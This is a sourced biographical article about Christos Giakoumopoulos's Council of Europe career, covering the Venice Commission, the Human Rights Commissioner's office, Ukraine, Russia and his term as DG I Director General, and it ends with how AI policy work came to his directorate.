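# Christos Giakoumopoulos: career at the Council of Europe and the arrival of AI in his directorate

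## What does the Council of Europe's Director General of Human Rights and Rule of Law do?

Christos Giakoumopoulos is a Greek lawyer who headed the Directorate General of Human Rights and Rule of Law (DG I) at the Council of Europe from 1 August 2017 until Gianluca Esposito took over on 1 August 2024. His name comes up in AI governance because DG I supported the committee that negotiated the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on artificial intelligence and human rights, democracy and the rule of law that governments adopted on 17 May 2024. The director general is mostly a senior civil servant rather than a policymaker, and what he can do depends on how the Council of Europe works.

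The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg. Ten governments founded it in 1949, and it now has 46 member states. Its founding treaty, the Statute, requires every member to accept the rule of law and human rights, and excludes national defence from the organisation's remit. Russia was a member from 1996 until 16 March 2022.

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, which has an institution called the "European Council". All 27 EU states belong to the Council of Europe, as do nineteen others, including the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland and Ukraine, according to its *Member States* page. The most important difference here is in the two organisations' legal powers. Jörg Polakiewicz pointed out in *Treaty-making in the Council of Europe* (1999), a handbook he wrote while working in the organisation's treaty office, that EU law can take direct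 effect in every EU member state, whereas the Council of Europe has no legislative power. It can draft a treaty and offer it to governments, and each government then decides whether to join.

### Who decides and who serves

The Statute gives the organisation two organs, the Committee of Ministers and the Parliamentary Assembly. In the Committee, each state's foreign minister, or more often a deputy, casts one vote. Governments use it to set up expert committees, adopt treaties and pass the budget. The Assembly's 306 members come from national parliaments. They debate and make recommendations but cannot legislate. They also elect the Secretary General, the judges of the European Court of Human Rights and the Commissioner for Human Rights.

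The Court is separate from both organs because it was created by the European Convention on Human Rights, the 1950 treaty whose application it reviews. Its judgments bind the states concerned, as the Council of Europe explains in its guide to telling the two organisations' institutions apart. The Committee of Ministers then checks whether those states carry the judgments out.

The Secretariat is the permanent staff that serves the two organs. The Secretary General runs it, answers to the Committee of Ministers for its work and appoints everyone below the rank of Deputy Secretary General. Every official solemnly declares that they will not seek or take instructions from any government. So a Greek Director General does not represent Greece, and he has no mandate of his own from an electorate or parliament.

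The staff can still take an active role. CVCE's *The Secretariat* (2012), a short account from a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, describes how the Secretariat quickly grew beyond administrative support and played an important part in "providing suggestions and guidance". This influence is hard to trace because officials exercise it through drafts and conversations that are seldom attributed to them.

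### What DG I is for

The Council of Europe's published mandate for DG I covers torture prevention, the execution of Court judgments, bioethics, corruption, money laundering, cybercrime, prisons, data protection, the independence of courts, sport and, near the end of the list, artificial intelligence. The online text dates from the end of his tenure or later, and it describes a bigger job than he took on in 2017. It includes the Register of Damage for Ukraine and the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, neither of which existed then.

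DG I advises the Secretary General on law and policy. It supports the Committee of Ministers and the intergovernmental committees, in which national experts prepare standards on subjects such as crime, human rights and biomedicine. It staffs the secretariats of bodies that check whether states meet their commitments. It also runs projects with states that want, or have agreed to accept, help in meeting the standards.

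One of DG I's objectives is "to elaborate and evaluate legal standards", including conventions, but it isn't responsible for the draft text of treaties. The table of responsibilities in the Council of Europe's *Guide to procedures applicable to the daily management of acts* (2020), a manual from its Treaty Office, assigns that to a committee of experts or a steering committee. DG I's staff work for those committees and may well write the wording, but the committee has to accept it.

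The Council of Europe's *The Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law* describes this work as a "strategic triangle" of standard-setting, monitoring and co-operation.

Data protection is one example of standard-setting. In 1981 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty on the automatic processing of personal data, known as Convention 108. Ministers adopted a protocol to amend it in Elsinore on 18 May 2018, and states could sign the protocol from 10 October that year. Twenty member states and Uruguay are on the list of signatories for the signing ceremony.

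In its monitoring work, DG I provides the secretariat for the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), which sends independent experts into prisons, police stations and other places of detention. A Council of Europe chart from September 2023 lists Giakoumopoulos as the CPT's acting Executive Secretary, in addition to his main job. A Director General can make sure that the experts have staff, but should not influence their findings, which remain the CPT's own.

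Co-operation often means training. The Council of Europe trains judges, prosecutors and lawyers through a programme called Human Rights Education for Legal Professionals (HELP). It launched the second phase of "HELP in Russia" in November 2018, and the speech list in its *Director General Christos Giakoumopoulos* includes his welcoming address. A Director General has the most freedom to act in this part of the job, because he can arrange access to a ministry and keep a project moving without waiting for 46 governments to agree on a text.

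He does all this through three directorates and the secretariat of the Venice Commission, which sit beneath him in the chart that the Council of Europe (2024) issued that February. Heads of department sit below the directors. The Secretary General is above him, with a Private Office that approves texts prepared by the Secretariat and authorises their issue, according to the Council of Europe's *Organisation and Mandates of the Secretariat*.

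### How a treaty gets made, and where a Director General comes in

The committee rules refer to "the Secretary General" and "the Secretariat" and give a Director General no powers by title. A Director General acts under them only on the Secretary General's behalf. The current version, the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), took effect on 1 January 2022 and so covers the last two and a half years of Giakoumopoulos's tenure. A 2011 resolution applied before that.

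A treaty negotiation needs a mandate from the Committee of Ministers. The idea for a treaty may come from the Committee itself, the Assembly, the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities, a conference of specialised ministers or a standing expert committee. In 1999 Polakiewicz found that the Assembly had started more treaties than any other body. The Secretary General presents the terms of reference, which set the negotiating committee's tasks, deadline and membership, and the governments approve them along with the budget and the number of staff. A Director General can have considerable influence at this stage because he advises the Secretary General, but he cannot launch a negotiation that governments do not want.

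Each member state's government chooses its own expert for the committee, a representative of "the highest possible rank in the relevant field", who is usually a public official acting on the government's instructions. The committee elects its own chair for a one-year term, renewable once. The Secretary General provides the committee's secretary and other staff, so in practice the Director General presumably has some say over staffing, but he has none over the choice of members or chair.

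During the negotiation of a treaty, the Secretariat prepares and circulates the documents, drafts the meeting reports and draws up the draft agenda in close consultation with the chair. The Secretary General or a representative may speak at any time on any subject under discussion. If a Director General influences the treaty's wording, it is most likely at this stage, because a committee that starts from a staff paper will probably keep some of it. But Secretariat officials cannot vote, and the committee can amend or reject anything they propose.

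The experts' decision rules also limit the staff, who can find compromise wording but cannot settle a disagreement by producing a majority. Steering committees, which plan the work for a whole field, decide by two-thirds of the votes cast. Other committees do not vote on substance. They make unanimous recommendations or, if they cannot agree, a majority recommendation with the dissents attached, a rule that dates back to at least 1976. Polakiewicz's practical reason for seeking agreement was that fewer states would ratify a text pushed through by majority.

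The same committee writes an explanatory report to go with the treaty. The report helps later readers interpret the text but doesn't bind them. It normally doesn't record which delegation wanted what, and the committees meet in private, so it is hard to work out who shaped a given article.

The finished draft goes to the Committee of Ministers, which since 1999 has undertaken to ask the Assembly for an opinion on all treaties except purely technical ones. Adoption requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all the states entitled to sit. According to Polakiewicz, the ministers rarely change much at this point, though they do settle political questions that the experts could not. In the 1990s, for example, the experts drafting a convention on national minorities left several options open for who should monitor it, and the Committee of Ministers gave the task to itself, with an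 advisory committee to help. A Director General can brief the ministers' deputies and answer their questions, but the decision is theirs.

Next the treaty opens for signature. Until 1993 a single government could block this step even after adoption, and a draft convention on underwater heritage, ready in 1985, never opened because Greece and Turkey disagreed over how far it would apply in the Aegean. The ordinary two-thirds rule now applies. The Treaty Office, which belongs to a separate legal directorate, takes over the practical work from DG I. In the running order for the data protection ceremony of October 2018, the Secretary General, the chair of the Committee of Ministers, the Head of Protocol and the Director of Legal Advice all have parts, but the Director General of Human Rights does not.

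By signing a convention, a state signals only that it intends to be bound. It becomes bound when it ratifies, usually after its parliament has agreed, and a government that voted for the text in Strasbourg has no duty to ratify it. The Council of Europe's *About Treaties* explains that the conventions "owe their legal existence to the consent" of the states that sign and ratify them, and are not acts of the organisation. Most are also open to non-members.

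The AI treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states, and enters into force three months or slightly more after that condition is met, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026, two years after the treaty's adoption. Albania's signature a month later brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). At this stage a Director General can encourage governments, explain the text and offer help with the domestic law that ratification requires, but he cannot make anyone ratify.

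The pace also depends mostly on governments. After the deaths at the Heysel football stadium in Brussels on 29 May 1985, governments urgently wanted a convention on spectator violence, and it was drafted, adopted, signed and in force by 1 November. The Secretariat spent years on the underwater heritage draft, on which governments could not agree. A change in the Secretariat's ability is unlikely to explain the difference.

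### The four bodies on his earlier CV

Before he reached DG I, Giakoumopoulos worked in or for four other parts of this system. Two of them stand outside the directorate.

The Registry is the European Court of Human Rights' own staff. Its lawyers process applications, research case law and prepare files for the judges, including draft decisions and judgments. DG I can liaise with the Registry, mainly about carrying out judgments, but cannot direct it because the Registrar works under the authority of the Court's President.

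The Committee of Ministers created the office of Commissioner for Human Rights in 1999. The Commissioner visits countries, reports on the findings, supports ombudsmen and human rights defenders, and may intervene as a third party in cases before the Court. The office's staff answer to the Commissioner, under the Secretary General's overall authority. DG I's role is again to exchange information.

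The other two have a secretariat inside DG I. Both are based on a partial agreement, which lets some member states pursue an activity while others stay out. The Venice Commission, formally the European Commission for Democracy through Law, advises states on constitutional law. Its secretariat has two divisions for opinions and reports and a third for constitutional justice and co-operation. The Director General is the administrative superior of the staff who prepare the opinions, but the Commission's members adopt them.

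The Council of Europe Development Bank is the exception. It lends for social projects, is based in Paris and has its own management. DG I has a department for the partial agreement behind the Bank but does not run the Bank.

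## Which posts did he hold before 2017?

It is unclear where Giakoumopoulos trained as a lawyer. Neither the Council of Europe's English biography nor its shorter French one, *Directeur général Christos Giakoumopoulos*, gives a university, degree or bar membership. Both list his languages as Greek, French, English, German and Italian.

His career is better documented. He spent thirty years at the Council of Europe and its Development Bank before he became Director General, and none of his job titles in that time referred to technology. The English biography gives these posts and dates:

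| Dates | Post | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Joined the staff | Council of Europe |
| Undated | Titles not given | Registry of the European Court of Human Rights |
| Undated | Titles not given | Directorate of Legal Affairs |
| 1994–2002 | Deputy Executive Secretary | Venice Commission |
| 2002–2004 | Director of the Office | Commissioner for Human Rights |
| Undated (2004–2006 implied) | General Counsel and Director General for Legal and Administrative Affairs | Council of Europe Development Bank |
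| 2006–2011 | Director of Monitoring | DG I |
| 2011–2017 | Director of Human Rights | DG I |
| June 2014–September 2016 | Secretary General's Advisor for Ukraine (alongside the post above) | Secretariat |

*Christos Giakoumopoulos*, an author note in the Catalan journal Revista IDEES, lists the same posts and years in nearly the same words. The journal probably took them from the official biography, so the note does little to confirm them.

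The French biography lists the Registry first, so he may have begun there. He probably held both early posts between 1987 and 1994, but the biographies don't describe his work in either.

### Constitutions in the 1990s

Giakoumopoulos joined the Venice Commission's secretariat as second-in-command in 1994, four years after the Commission was founded. According to the constitutional lawyer Cesare Pinelli, the Commission's main work in its first decade was advising formerly communist countries on their new constitutions. The advice was not binding, but Pinelli writes that governments often followed it in the final text.

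Giakoumopoulos looked back on this work in *JapanCoE25 Now and Then* (2021), an interview from the Consulate-General of Japan in Strasbourg marking 25 years of Japan's observer status at the Council of Europe. He said constitutional reforms "were at the center of our activities". Many states needed them to move to democracy and join the Council of Europe, and some later needed them to join the European Union. He recalled an "unprecedented enthusiasm" for democracy, human rights and the rule of law. By 2021 he saw less room for civil society, growing mistrust of democratic institutions and declining multilateralism.

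Ukraine's case supports the connection he drew between new constitutions and membership, though a friendly anniversary interview is weak evidence of the mood in 1996. Ukraine joined in November 1995 with a constitution from 1978, when it was still a Soviet republic. Serhiy Holovaty, who was Ukraine's member of the Venice Commission, explains in *Backbone of the Rule of Law* that the country was admitted on the basis of a Commission opinion that it had good prospects of meeting the organisation's standards. He adds that the terms of accession called for a new constitution. Ukraine adopted one on 28 June 1996, and the Commission assessed it the following year.

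Georgia began working with the Commission on a new constitution only in 1994, after a difficult period following independence. In a survey of the Commission's constitutional work, Markert describes written comments on two drafts, in 1994 and 1995, and meetings in Tbilisi and Venice. Much of the discussion was about how to divide power between the centre and the regions, because some regions wanted to break away. The Commission found the later draft much better, and Georgia adopted its constitution in August 1995.

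The Venice Commission's list of opinions on Albania includes two from 1995, on judicial organisation and the electoral law, and one from 1997 on the constitution. In 1998 and 1999 the Commission examined the country's High Council of Justice, its Supreme Court and whether its constitution allowed the death penalty.

It is hard to tell how much of this Giakoumopoulos did himself. The closest thing to a job description for the secretariat's leadership is the Council of Europe's biography *Gianni Buquicchio*, about the official who helped build up the Commission and later became its president. It credits Buquicchio with the "conception and follow-up" of projects on constitutional reform and new democratic institutions. A deputy in the secretariat presumably shared that work, which would have involved much contact with governments and their drafters. But Giakoumopoulos was not a member of the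 Commission, so he could not adopt its opinions.

### Visits with the Commissioner for Human Rights

In 2002 Giakoumopoulos became Director of the Office of Álvaro Gil-Robles, the first Commissioner for Human Rights, who had started on 15 October 1999, according to the Council of Europe. This part of Giakoumopoulos's career is easier to follow because Gil-Robles named his travelling companions in his reports.

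One of the visits was to Greece, from 2 to 5 June 2002. In *Report on his visit to the Hellenic Republic*, Gil-Robles (2002) writes that he travelled to Athens with Giakoumopoulos and another member of staff, Gregory Mathieu. Gil-Robles met ministers, senior judges, the Ombudsman and religious leaders, and went to the Athens police headquarters, whose seventh floor held foreigners awaiting expulsion.

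Gil-Robles criticised some Greek laws and practices. He backed a proposal to repeal laws from 1938 and 1939 that still made proselytism a crime. He thought the local Orthodox bishop should not have a say, even a non-binding one, when another faith wanted to build a place of worship. Athens had no official mosque, and its Muslims were praying in basements and garages. Conscientious objectors had to serve 18 months longer than conscripts, which he called disproportionate.

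During the visit, Gil-Robles also found some 20 Roma families living without running water at Aspropyrgos, on the outskirts of Athens. He raised this with the Secretary General of the Interior Ministry, in person and in writing. On 28 June the ministry responded by reminding the mayor that he had money for improving Roma living conditions and telling him to take urgent measures on the water supply.

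The report is in Gil-Robles's own voice throughout, so we cannot know which meetings Giakoumopoulos attended or which passages he drafted. Still, Giakoumopoulos, who is Greek, was the Commissioner's senior aide on a visit that ended in public criticism of Greece, consistent with the independence staff are supposed to have from their own governments.

A year later the same three men went to Cyprus, from 25 to 29 June 2003. Gil-Robles's *Report on his visit to Cyprus* (2004) lists stops at the main prison in Nicosia, a police detention centre for foreigners and a psychiatric clinic in Limassol. He also crossed to the north, which the government does not control. There he met Turkish Cypriot party leaders, lawyers and journalists, representatives of the Turkish Cypriot leader Rauf Denktaş, and Greek Cypriots in two villages on the Karpas peninsula.

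The Nicosia prison was in good condition, but on the day of the visit Cyprus was holding 24 people in prison for debt. One was a young man who had failed to pay damages after a road accident. Gil-Robles objected that a debtor cannot earn the money he owes while in prison, and that the state can seize any assets he has. Other Cypriots imprisoned for debt, or threatened with prison, later complained to his office. Gil-Robles also inspected the building site of a reception centre for asylum seekers near Kofinou. He judged it unsuitable, particularly for families with children, because it stood on arid land behind a wire fence, far from any town.

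The office did more than organise visits. Its annual report for 2002 (Council of Europe, 2003) includes an opinion on the powers of the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission and the conclusions of two seminars, one in Moscow on human rights in the armed forces and one in Louvain-la-Neuve on religion and culture. As director, Giakoumopoulos would have helped run this work, though the positions were the Commissioner's.

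### The Bank and the return to Strasbourg

He probably worked at the Development Bank in Paris from 2004 to 2006, though the biographies give no years for the job. He left the Commissioner's office in 2004. The Council of Europe's *Speakers' biographies*, from a 2021 conference, places the Bank job before his time at the "Directorate General of Human Rights", which he joined in 2006.

According to a job advertisement from the Council of Europe Development Bank, lawyers in its general counsel's office now advise the Bank's management and governing bodies on the projects it finances and on raising money in the capital markets. They also manage litigation. Giakoumopoulos's duties may have been different, and his second title suggests that he also ran part of the administration. Either way, the job was a change from constitutions and prison visits, and it would have given him experience of management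 and finance.

In 2006 he returned to human rights work as Director of Monitoring. The biographies give only the title and the years, not the monitoring bodies he was responsible for. The Cyprus report, from his previous job in Strasbourg, shows what such bodies contribute. A Commissioner on a five-day visit needs their records to know what to ask about, and Gil-Robles relied on the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture for much of what he wrote about the Cypriot police. Its experts had visited the island in 2000 and heard allegations of kicks, beatings with truncheons and electric shocks, some severe enough to count as torture.

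### Director of Human Rights and adviser on Ukraine

Giakoumopoulos became Director of Human Rights in 2011. Three years later he took on Ukraine as well.

The Council of Europe set up an emergency programme for Ukraine in April 2014, after the protests and killings in Kyiv that winter. Its 65 activities ranged from training election observers to advising on the constitution. Thirteen governments, including Japan's, paid for it through voluntary contributions. The programme included a special adviser to help the Ukrainian authorities with reform.

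His official biography dates this role from June 2014. The Council of Europe's *Co-operation with Ukraine* (2014), a progress report from that September, gives his start date as 3 July, after Jeroen Schokkenbroek held the post from March to June. The progress report is better evidence of when he began work because it was written within three months. Perhaps the Secretary General chose him in June and he started in July.

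The exact date affects what he can take credit for. The progress report gives a single list of the legislation that the two advisers worked on, but parliament had passed several of the laws before 3 July, including a law on vetting judges (8 April) and anti-discrimination amendments (15 May). Reform of the constitution, the courts and the prosecution service was still going on when Giakoumopoulos took over.

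His own work that summer was mostly meetings. He was in Kyiv on 14 and 15 July, where he discussed court reform with Yaroslav Romaniuk, the President of the Supreme Court. On 17 July he went to Brussels to co-ordinate with the European Union. He was back in Ukraine from 25 to 29 August and discussed law enforcement reform with the Interior Minister, Arsen Avakov, and judicial reform with the Prosecutor General, Vitaliy Yarema. He also met Dmytro Shymkiv, a deputy head of the presidential administration, to discuss working with the President's new National Reform Council. The progress report does not record the outcomes of these meetings.

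Ukraine now wanted to amend the constitution it had adopted in 1996, while he was at the Venice Commission. It sent its draft amendments to the Commission on 2 July 2014, the day before he took over as adviser, and received a draft opinion by 24 July. His experience at the Commission must have been useful and may be one reason the Secretary General picked him, though the progress report gives no reason.

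As the Secretary General's Special Advisor for Ukraine, Giakoumopoulos also spoke publicly for the Council of Europe. On 25 and 26 September 2014, a congress of Ukrainian judges elected members of the High Council of Justice, a body with a say in judicial appointments. The Council of Europe's *The Special Advisor of the Secretary General for Ukraine Christos Giakoumopoulos welcomes* (2014) begins with his approval, then gives what the Council of Europe "considers" without distinguishing the two. The statement is evidence of the institution's position, but little evidence of his personal views.

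He was blunter about the investigations into the killings on the Maidan, Kyiv's main square, and the deaths in Odesa in 2014. The Secretary General had set up a three-member panel to check whether Ukraine was investigating the violence as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Sir Nicolas Bratza, a former President of the Court, chaired it, and Giakoumopoulos was not a member. After the panel reported on both cases, Giakoumopoulos told the Ukrainian weekly *Dzerkalo Tyzhnia* that it had found violations of basic rights in each and that the authorities must correct the failings where they could.

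The Kyiv Post's *European diplomat claims world will condemn Ukraine if it does not investigate* presented the interview as a warning of international condemnation. Giakoumopoulos is milder in the passage it quotes directly, where he called the panel's work "a supporting process for Ukrainian authorities" and made no threat.

He gave up the Ukraine role in September 2016. Régis Brillat held it by 6 July 2017, when he addressed ministers as the Secretary General's special adviser (Brillat, 2017, *Ukraine Reform Conference*).

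Giakoumopoulos remained Director of Human Rights until the end of July 2017. The official list of his speeches includes three from that June. He spoke in Istanbul about appeals and individual applications to the constitutional court, in Strasbourg at the annual conference of the HELP training network, and in Brno about the binding effect of court decisions. The list starts that month, so it covers only the last two months of his six years in the post.

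## What did he do as Director General from 2017 to 2024?

Giakoumopoulos became Director General on 1 August 2017, after eleven years as a director in the same part of the Secretariat. His predecessor, Philippe Boillat, had retired that July, according to *Russia and the European Court of Human Rights*, a conference page from the International and Comparative Law Research Center, a Russian institute. Both men spoke at the conference. The official biographies don't explain why Giakoumopoulos got the job.

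### What he spoke about

The speech list on his Council of Europe page is the best guide to what occupied him. It has 42 entries from September 2017 to September 2023, counting a symposium listed twice as one. It covers only public appearances, so it leaves out the running of the directorate, which presumably took up most of his time. It is also missing the Russian conference he helped open on 27 October 2017, and has no entries under its 2024 heading.

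Ten of the 42 speeches were for events in Russia or with Russian hosts. Only France, which hosts the Council of Europe, had a comparable number. Turkey and Ukraine had two each. Both Turkish events were in Istanbul in 2019, one on effective remedies for human rights violations and the other to launch a project supporting the country's human rights action plan.

Many of the other entries are about courts. He spoke in Athens on making case law consistent, in Belgrade on trials that take too long, and in Chisinau on carrying out the European Court of Human Rights' judgments about Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. He also spoke to prison directors, to the board of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, and at events on the death penalty, drug consumption rooms and the pandemic. No title on the list mentions AI, although AI was the theme of a media ministers' conference in June 2021 where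 he was one of the Council of Europe's closing speakers.

### Russia before the expulsion

In his first four years, Giakoumopoulos argued for keeping Russia inside the European Convention on Human Rights system and settling disputes by talking. In May 2018, twenty years after Russia joined the Convention, he spoke in Saint Petersburg on two consecutive days. He said at Russia's Constitutional Court that there was "no conflict that cannot be resolved through constructive dialogue" and shared values (*Welcome Address by Christos Giakoumopoulos*, 2018).

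He went further the next day at the city's annual legal forum, where he offered his "personal view" that Russia had "never been so modern and European as we see it today". The Council of Europe's *Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and Russian Law* (2018) gives the text of his remarks. Most of what he said in Russia could have been the organisation's agreed line, but he made clear that this opinion was his own.

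The Russian justice minister, Alexander Konovalov, had also said that about 98% of the Court's judgments against Russia caused no controversy in the Russian legal system. Giakoumopoulos said this roughly matched the Council of Europe's own assessment. His optimism came with the condition that neither side "shut the door" on dialogue.

A state can accept a judgment without fixing the problem behind it, so the 98% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. He gave an example himself in October 2020, when he flew to Moscow to speak at MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university. The Council of Europe's *European Convention on Human Rights at 70* (2020) reports that he repeated the figure there. In the same speech he recalled that one of the first judgments against Russia, some twenty years earlier, had concerned bad conditions and excessive length of pre-trial detention. Hundreds of similar judgments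 followed, and he admitted that the underlying problem was "not yet fully resolved". He also said that the number of people in detention in Russia had fallen from almost a million to less than half a million, and he credited the Convention system with this.

A month later he addressed a Moscow conference of ombudsmen by video. In *Speech by Christos Giakoumopoulos* (2020), he praised the office of Russia's human rights commissioner, Tatiana Moskalkova, for initiatives that had helped improve prison medical care and remove cages from courtrooms. Russia would have been less comfortable with another point he made, that people living in conflict areas, which he called "grey zones", were entitled to all their Convention rights, and that the Court and other Council of Europe bodies must be able to work there "without any hindrance".

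His last Russian engagement on the list was a conference in Saint Petersburg on 7 July 2021 for prosecutors from 30 countries. The Council of Europe organised it with Russia's Prosecutor General, Igor Krasnov, and the International Association of Prosecutors. Russia had just given Krasnov's office the power to plead the state's cases in Strasbourg. Giakoumopoulos (2021), in *Role of Prosecutors in the Protection of Individual Rights and Public Interest*, called this "an important development" and looked forward to hearing how the office would improve the Convention's application in Russia. He added that leaving more to national authorities could work only if the justice system was "genuinely independent and fair", but he did not say whether Russia's was.

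In his JapanCoE25 interview in September 2021, he described the Council of Europe as covering the space "from Reykjavik to Vladivostok". Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and on 16 March the Committee of Ministers ended Russia's membership, so the Council no longer extended to Vladivostok.

He returned to the subject in *Human rights in Europe in the 21st century*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity for Revista IDEES. In the essay, which cites an event of October 2023, he wrote that it was "not difficult to identify the stages" by which Russia's commitment to the organisation's standards had deteriorated. He didn't list them, and he had given little hint of them in his speeches in Russia. He defended the attempts to keep Russia in the organisation, calling them "sincere efforts" by the Council of Europe and by some people in Russia.

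The speeches alone don't justify concluding that he had missed the warning signs. He was usually the guest of the officials he needed to persuade, and he may have emphasised what was going well so that they would keep talking to him. The "personal view" of 2018 is harder to explain this way, since he didn't have to offer it.

### Support for Ukraine and the Register of Damage

After Russia's expulsion, he represented the Council of Europe at a conference in The Hague on 14 July 2022 about accountability for crimes in Ukraine. In *Statement by Christos Giakoumopoulos at Ukraine Accountability Conference* (2022), he said that the Court could still hear cases about anything Russia did before 16 September 2022, six months after its membership ended. The Council of Europe was training and advising Ukrainians on investigating war crimes as the Convention requires, and on how courts could work remotely.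 He stressed that all 46 member states had agreed to this work.

A week later, he spoke to Ukrainian officials at an online meeting for the 25th anniversary of Ukraine's ratification of the Convention. Giakoumopoulos (2022), in *Opening speech by Christos Giakoumopoulos at the Online round table*, praised the country's reforms and its recent ratification of a treaty on violence against women. But he said its long-standing problems with unenforced court judgments and overlong proceedings could not "be put fully aside" because of the war. Two of the bodies that govern the Ukrainian judiciary were not functioning at the time. He had dealt with court reform in Ukraine eight years earlier as the Secretary General's adviser.

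The Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage for Ukraine at its summit of heads of state and government in Reykjavik in May 2023. The Register records claims for loss, injury and damage caused by Russia's aggression since 24 February 2022. Canada, the United States, Japan and the European Union were among those that agreed to create it. A Council of Europe chart from that July shows the Register under Giakoumopoulos's directorate, with its own executive director, Markiyan Kliuchkovskyi. Governments made the decision to create it, and the charts don't show what part Giakoumopoulos played.

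On 11 March 2024, he explained how the Register would work in a speech in Paris to the general assembly of IERDJ, a French institute for research on law and justice. Giakoumopoulos (2024) said in *Intervention de M. Christos Giakoumopoulos* that the Register should start taking claims that April, under a board chaired by Robert Spano, a former President of the Court. The Register would not pay claims itself. Payment would need a separate international agreement, perhaps with a commission to judge the claims and a fund to pay them.

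It was still unclear where the money to compensate Ukrainians would come from. Council of Europe experts had a mandate to draft a protocol on recovering criminal assets, including confiscation without a conviction. Giakoumopoulos said the protocol had no direct link to compensation, but that negotiators might find ways to make it useful for that.

### Migrants, stateless people and prisoners

His first listed speech on migration, given in Prague in his second month in office, was about the detention of migrant children. Later ones were about alternatives to detention and reuniting refugee children with their families.

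Giakoumopoulos gave his fullest account of statelessness in an interview with the European Network on Statelessness, a campaigning organisation (*Interview with Christos Giakoumopoulos*, apparently from 2018). He gave the example of a Syrian refugee who gives birth on the way to Europe. Some countries of origin let only fathers pass on nationality. If the father is absent and the mother lacks documents, the child may have no nationality or no way to prove one.

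He said that DG I could bring governments together to solve such cases, which often need more than one state to act. The steps he described were modest. The committee on legal co-operation would review how states establish the nationality of newly arrived migrants, especially children, then decide in 2019 whether to do more. Another group of experts was combining existing international standards on immigration detention into a single set of rules and had consulted outside organisations, including ENS. Giakoumopoulos promised that the drafters would consider these organisations' points about stateless people, who can face indefinite detention when no country will take them back.

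In 2023 he also temporarily ran the secretariat of the CPT, the anti-torture committee. According to the CPT's *33rd General Report* (2024), the previous Executive Secretary left in April 2023, and the committee expected a new one in 2024. Giakoumopoulos was acting Executive Secretary by 18 July 2023 and still had the role in the Council of Europe (2023) chart of 1 September. Hugh Chetwynd had the post by 1 February 2024, according to the Council of Europe's next chart.

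The CPT made 18 visits in 2023 and decided in October to resume its work in Ukraine. That month a delegation also went to Athens for talks about overcrowding, staff shortages and violence in Greek prisons. In March 2022 the CPT had opened a procedure against Greece that can end in a public statement. Giakoumopoulos was probably still acting Executive Secretary during the talks, so a Greek national would have been running the secretariat of a committee that was pressing Greece. The CPT's account of the meeting names the Greek ministers but not the members of its own delegation.

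### Court judgments, EU accession and the environment

In his speeches and writing, he consistently argued that human rights are most useful as law. At MGIMO in 2020 he said that the Convention had taken the politics out of some disputes because the Court deals with concrete complaints from individuals and follows strict judicial rules. In the Revista IDEES essay he wrote that people increasingly invoke human rights for obligations that have no legal basis, and he worried that rights may then lose their binding force and become "mere political demands". He thought that abuses in the war on terror, such as those at Abu Ghraib and the secret detention of prisoners in Europe, had done similar harm by making human rights look like a cover for Western power.

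If rights are law, states must carry out the judgments that enforce them. In the Paris speech, Giakoumopoulos called this obligation unconditional, but said the Council of Europe helped states meet it rather than trying to corner them. It offered them projects, expert advice and contact between the Court and national supreme courts. His example was France, which accounts for well under 1% of applications to the Court but has lost several cases over crowded prisons. In 2021, France created a way for prisoners to complain to a judge, and the Committee of Ministers was about to examine whether it worked in practice. Its finding would also affect whether the Court accepted future complaints from French prisoners.

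He was cautious about the European Union joining the Convention, which would let the Court review the EU's acts. The EU has had a legal duty to join since 2009, but in 2014 its Court of Justice rejected the first draft agreement. Negotiators provisionally agreed a new version in 2023 but left open how to handle alleged violations in the EU's foreign and security policy. Two pending judgments from the Court of Justice might resolve that issue. After that, the agreement would still need several opinions, adoption by the Committee of Ministers and ratification by all the parties, which he warned "can take a certain time".

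He set out two options for governments on the environment. They could add a right to a healthy environment to the European Convention on Human Rights through a protocol, which would let individuals take cases to the Court and win binding judgments. He considered this the essential advantage. But the right is partly collective, its scope is uncertain, and judgments about it could affect public policy in many other fields. The other option, a separate treaty, might raise fewer legal difficulties and could more easily cover companies and environmental campaigners, but it would not give people access to the Court.

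Giakoumopoulos did not say which he preferred. The steering committee for human rights was due to report that June, and governments would then decide whether they wanted a new instrument at all. A second project, a treaty on environmental crime, was further along. Experts had been drafting it since early 2023 to replace a 1998 treaty that never came into force.

The directorate had already expanded to accommodate this work, gaining a directorate for social rights, health and the environment between September 2023 and February 2024.

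### The handover in 2024

Gianluca Esposito succeeded Giakoumopoulos on 1 August 2024. He had been running the Private Office of the Secretary General and the Deputy Secretary General, according to the Council of Europe's *Director General Gianluca Esposito*, and had earlier led the secretariat of its anti-corruption body, GRECO. The Council of Europe lists Giakoumopoulos's term as 2017 to 2024 but gives no reason for his departure and mentions no later post. His archived biography is written as though he were still Director General.

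## How did artificial intelligence come under his directorate?

AI came to DG I because the directorate already handled many of the subjects in which AI was starting to cause legal problems. It was responsible for the Council of Europe's treaties on data protection and cybercrime, its work on media and the internet, and a commission that advises governments on running their courts. When governments decided in 2019 to look into a legal framework for AI, much of the staff's relevant experience was in DG I. This explanation is partly an inference, since AI affects nearly every part of the organisation, but the early history supports it.

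### Where the subject first came up

Thomas Schneider, a Swiss government official who led the negotiations on the Framework Convention on AI, told a panel in June 2024 that the Council of Europe's work on AI "probably" started in the committee on media and the information society. It was one of the first areas where AI "popped up", he said, according to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Main Topic 3* (2024). He connected this with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used data from millions of Facebook profiles for political campaigning. After that, he said, people realised that "algorithms have power". Schneider was speaking from memory, but he is a good witness because he had dealt with AI in both committees.

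A 2019 conference on AI also suggests that DG I was not the only part of the Council of Europe with a claim to the subject. The Council published the presentations on its freedom-of-expression pages. The speakers included Jan Kleijssen, who ran DG I's directorate for the information society and action against crime, but also the Director General of Democracy, the Commissioner for Human Rights, and the justice ministers of Finland and France.

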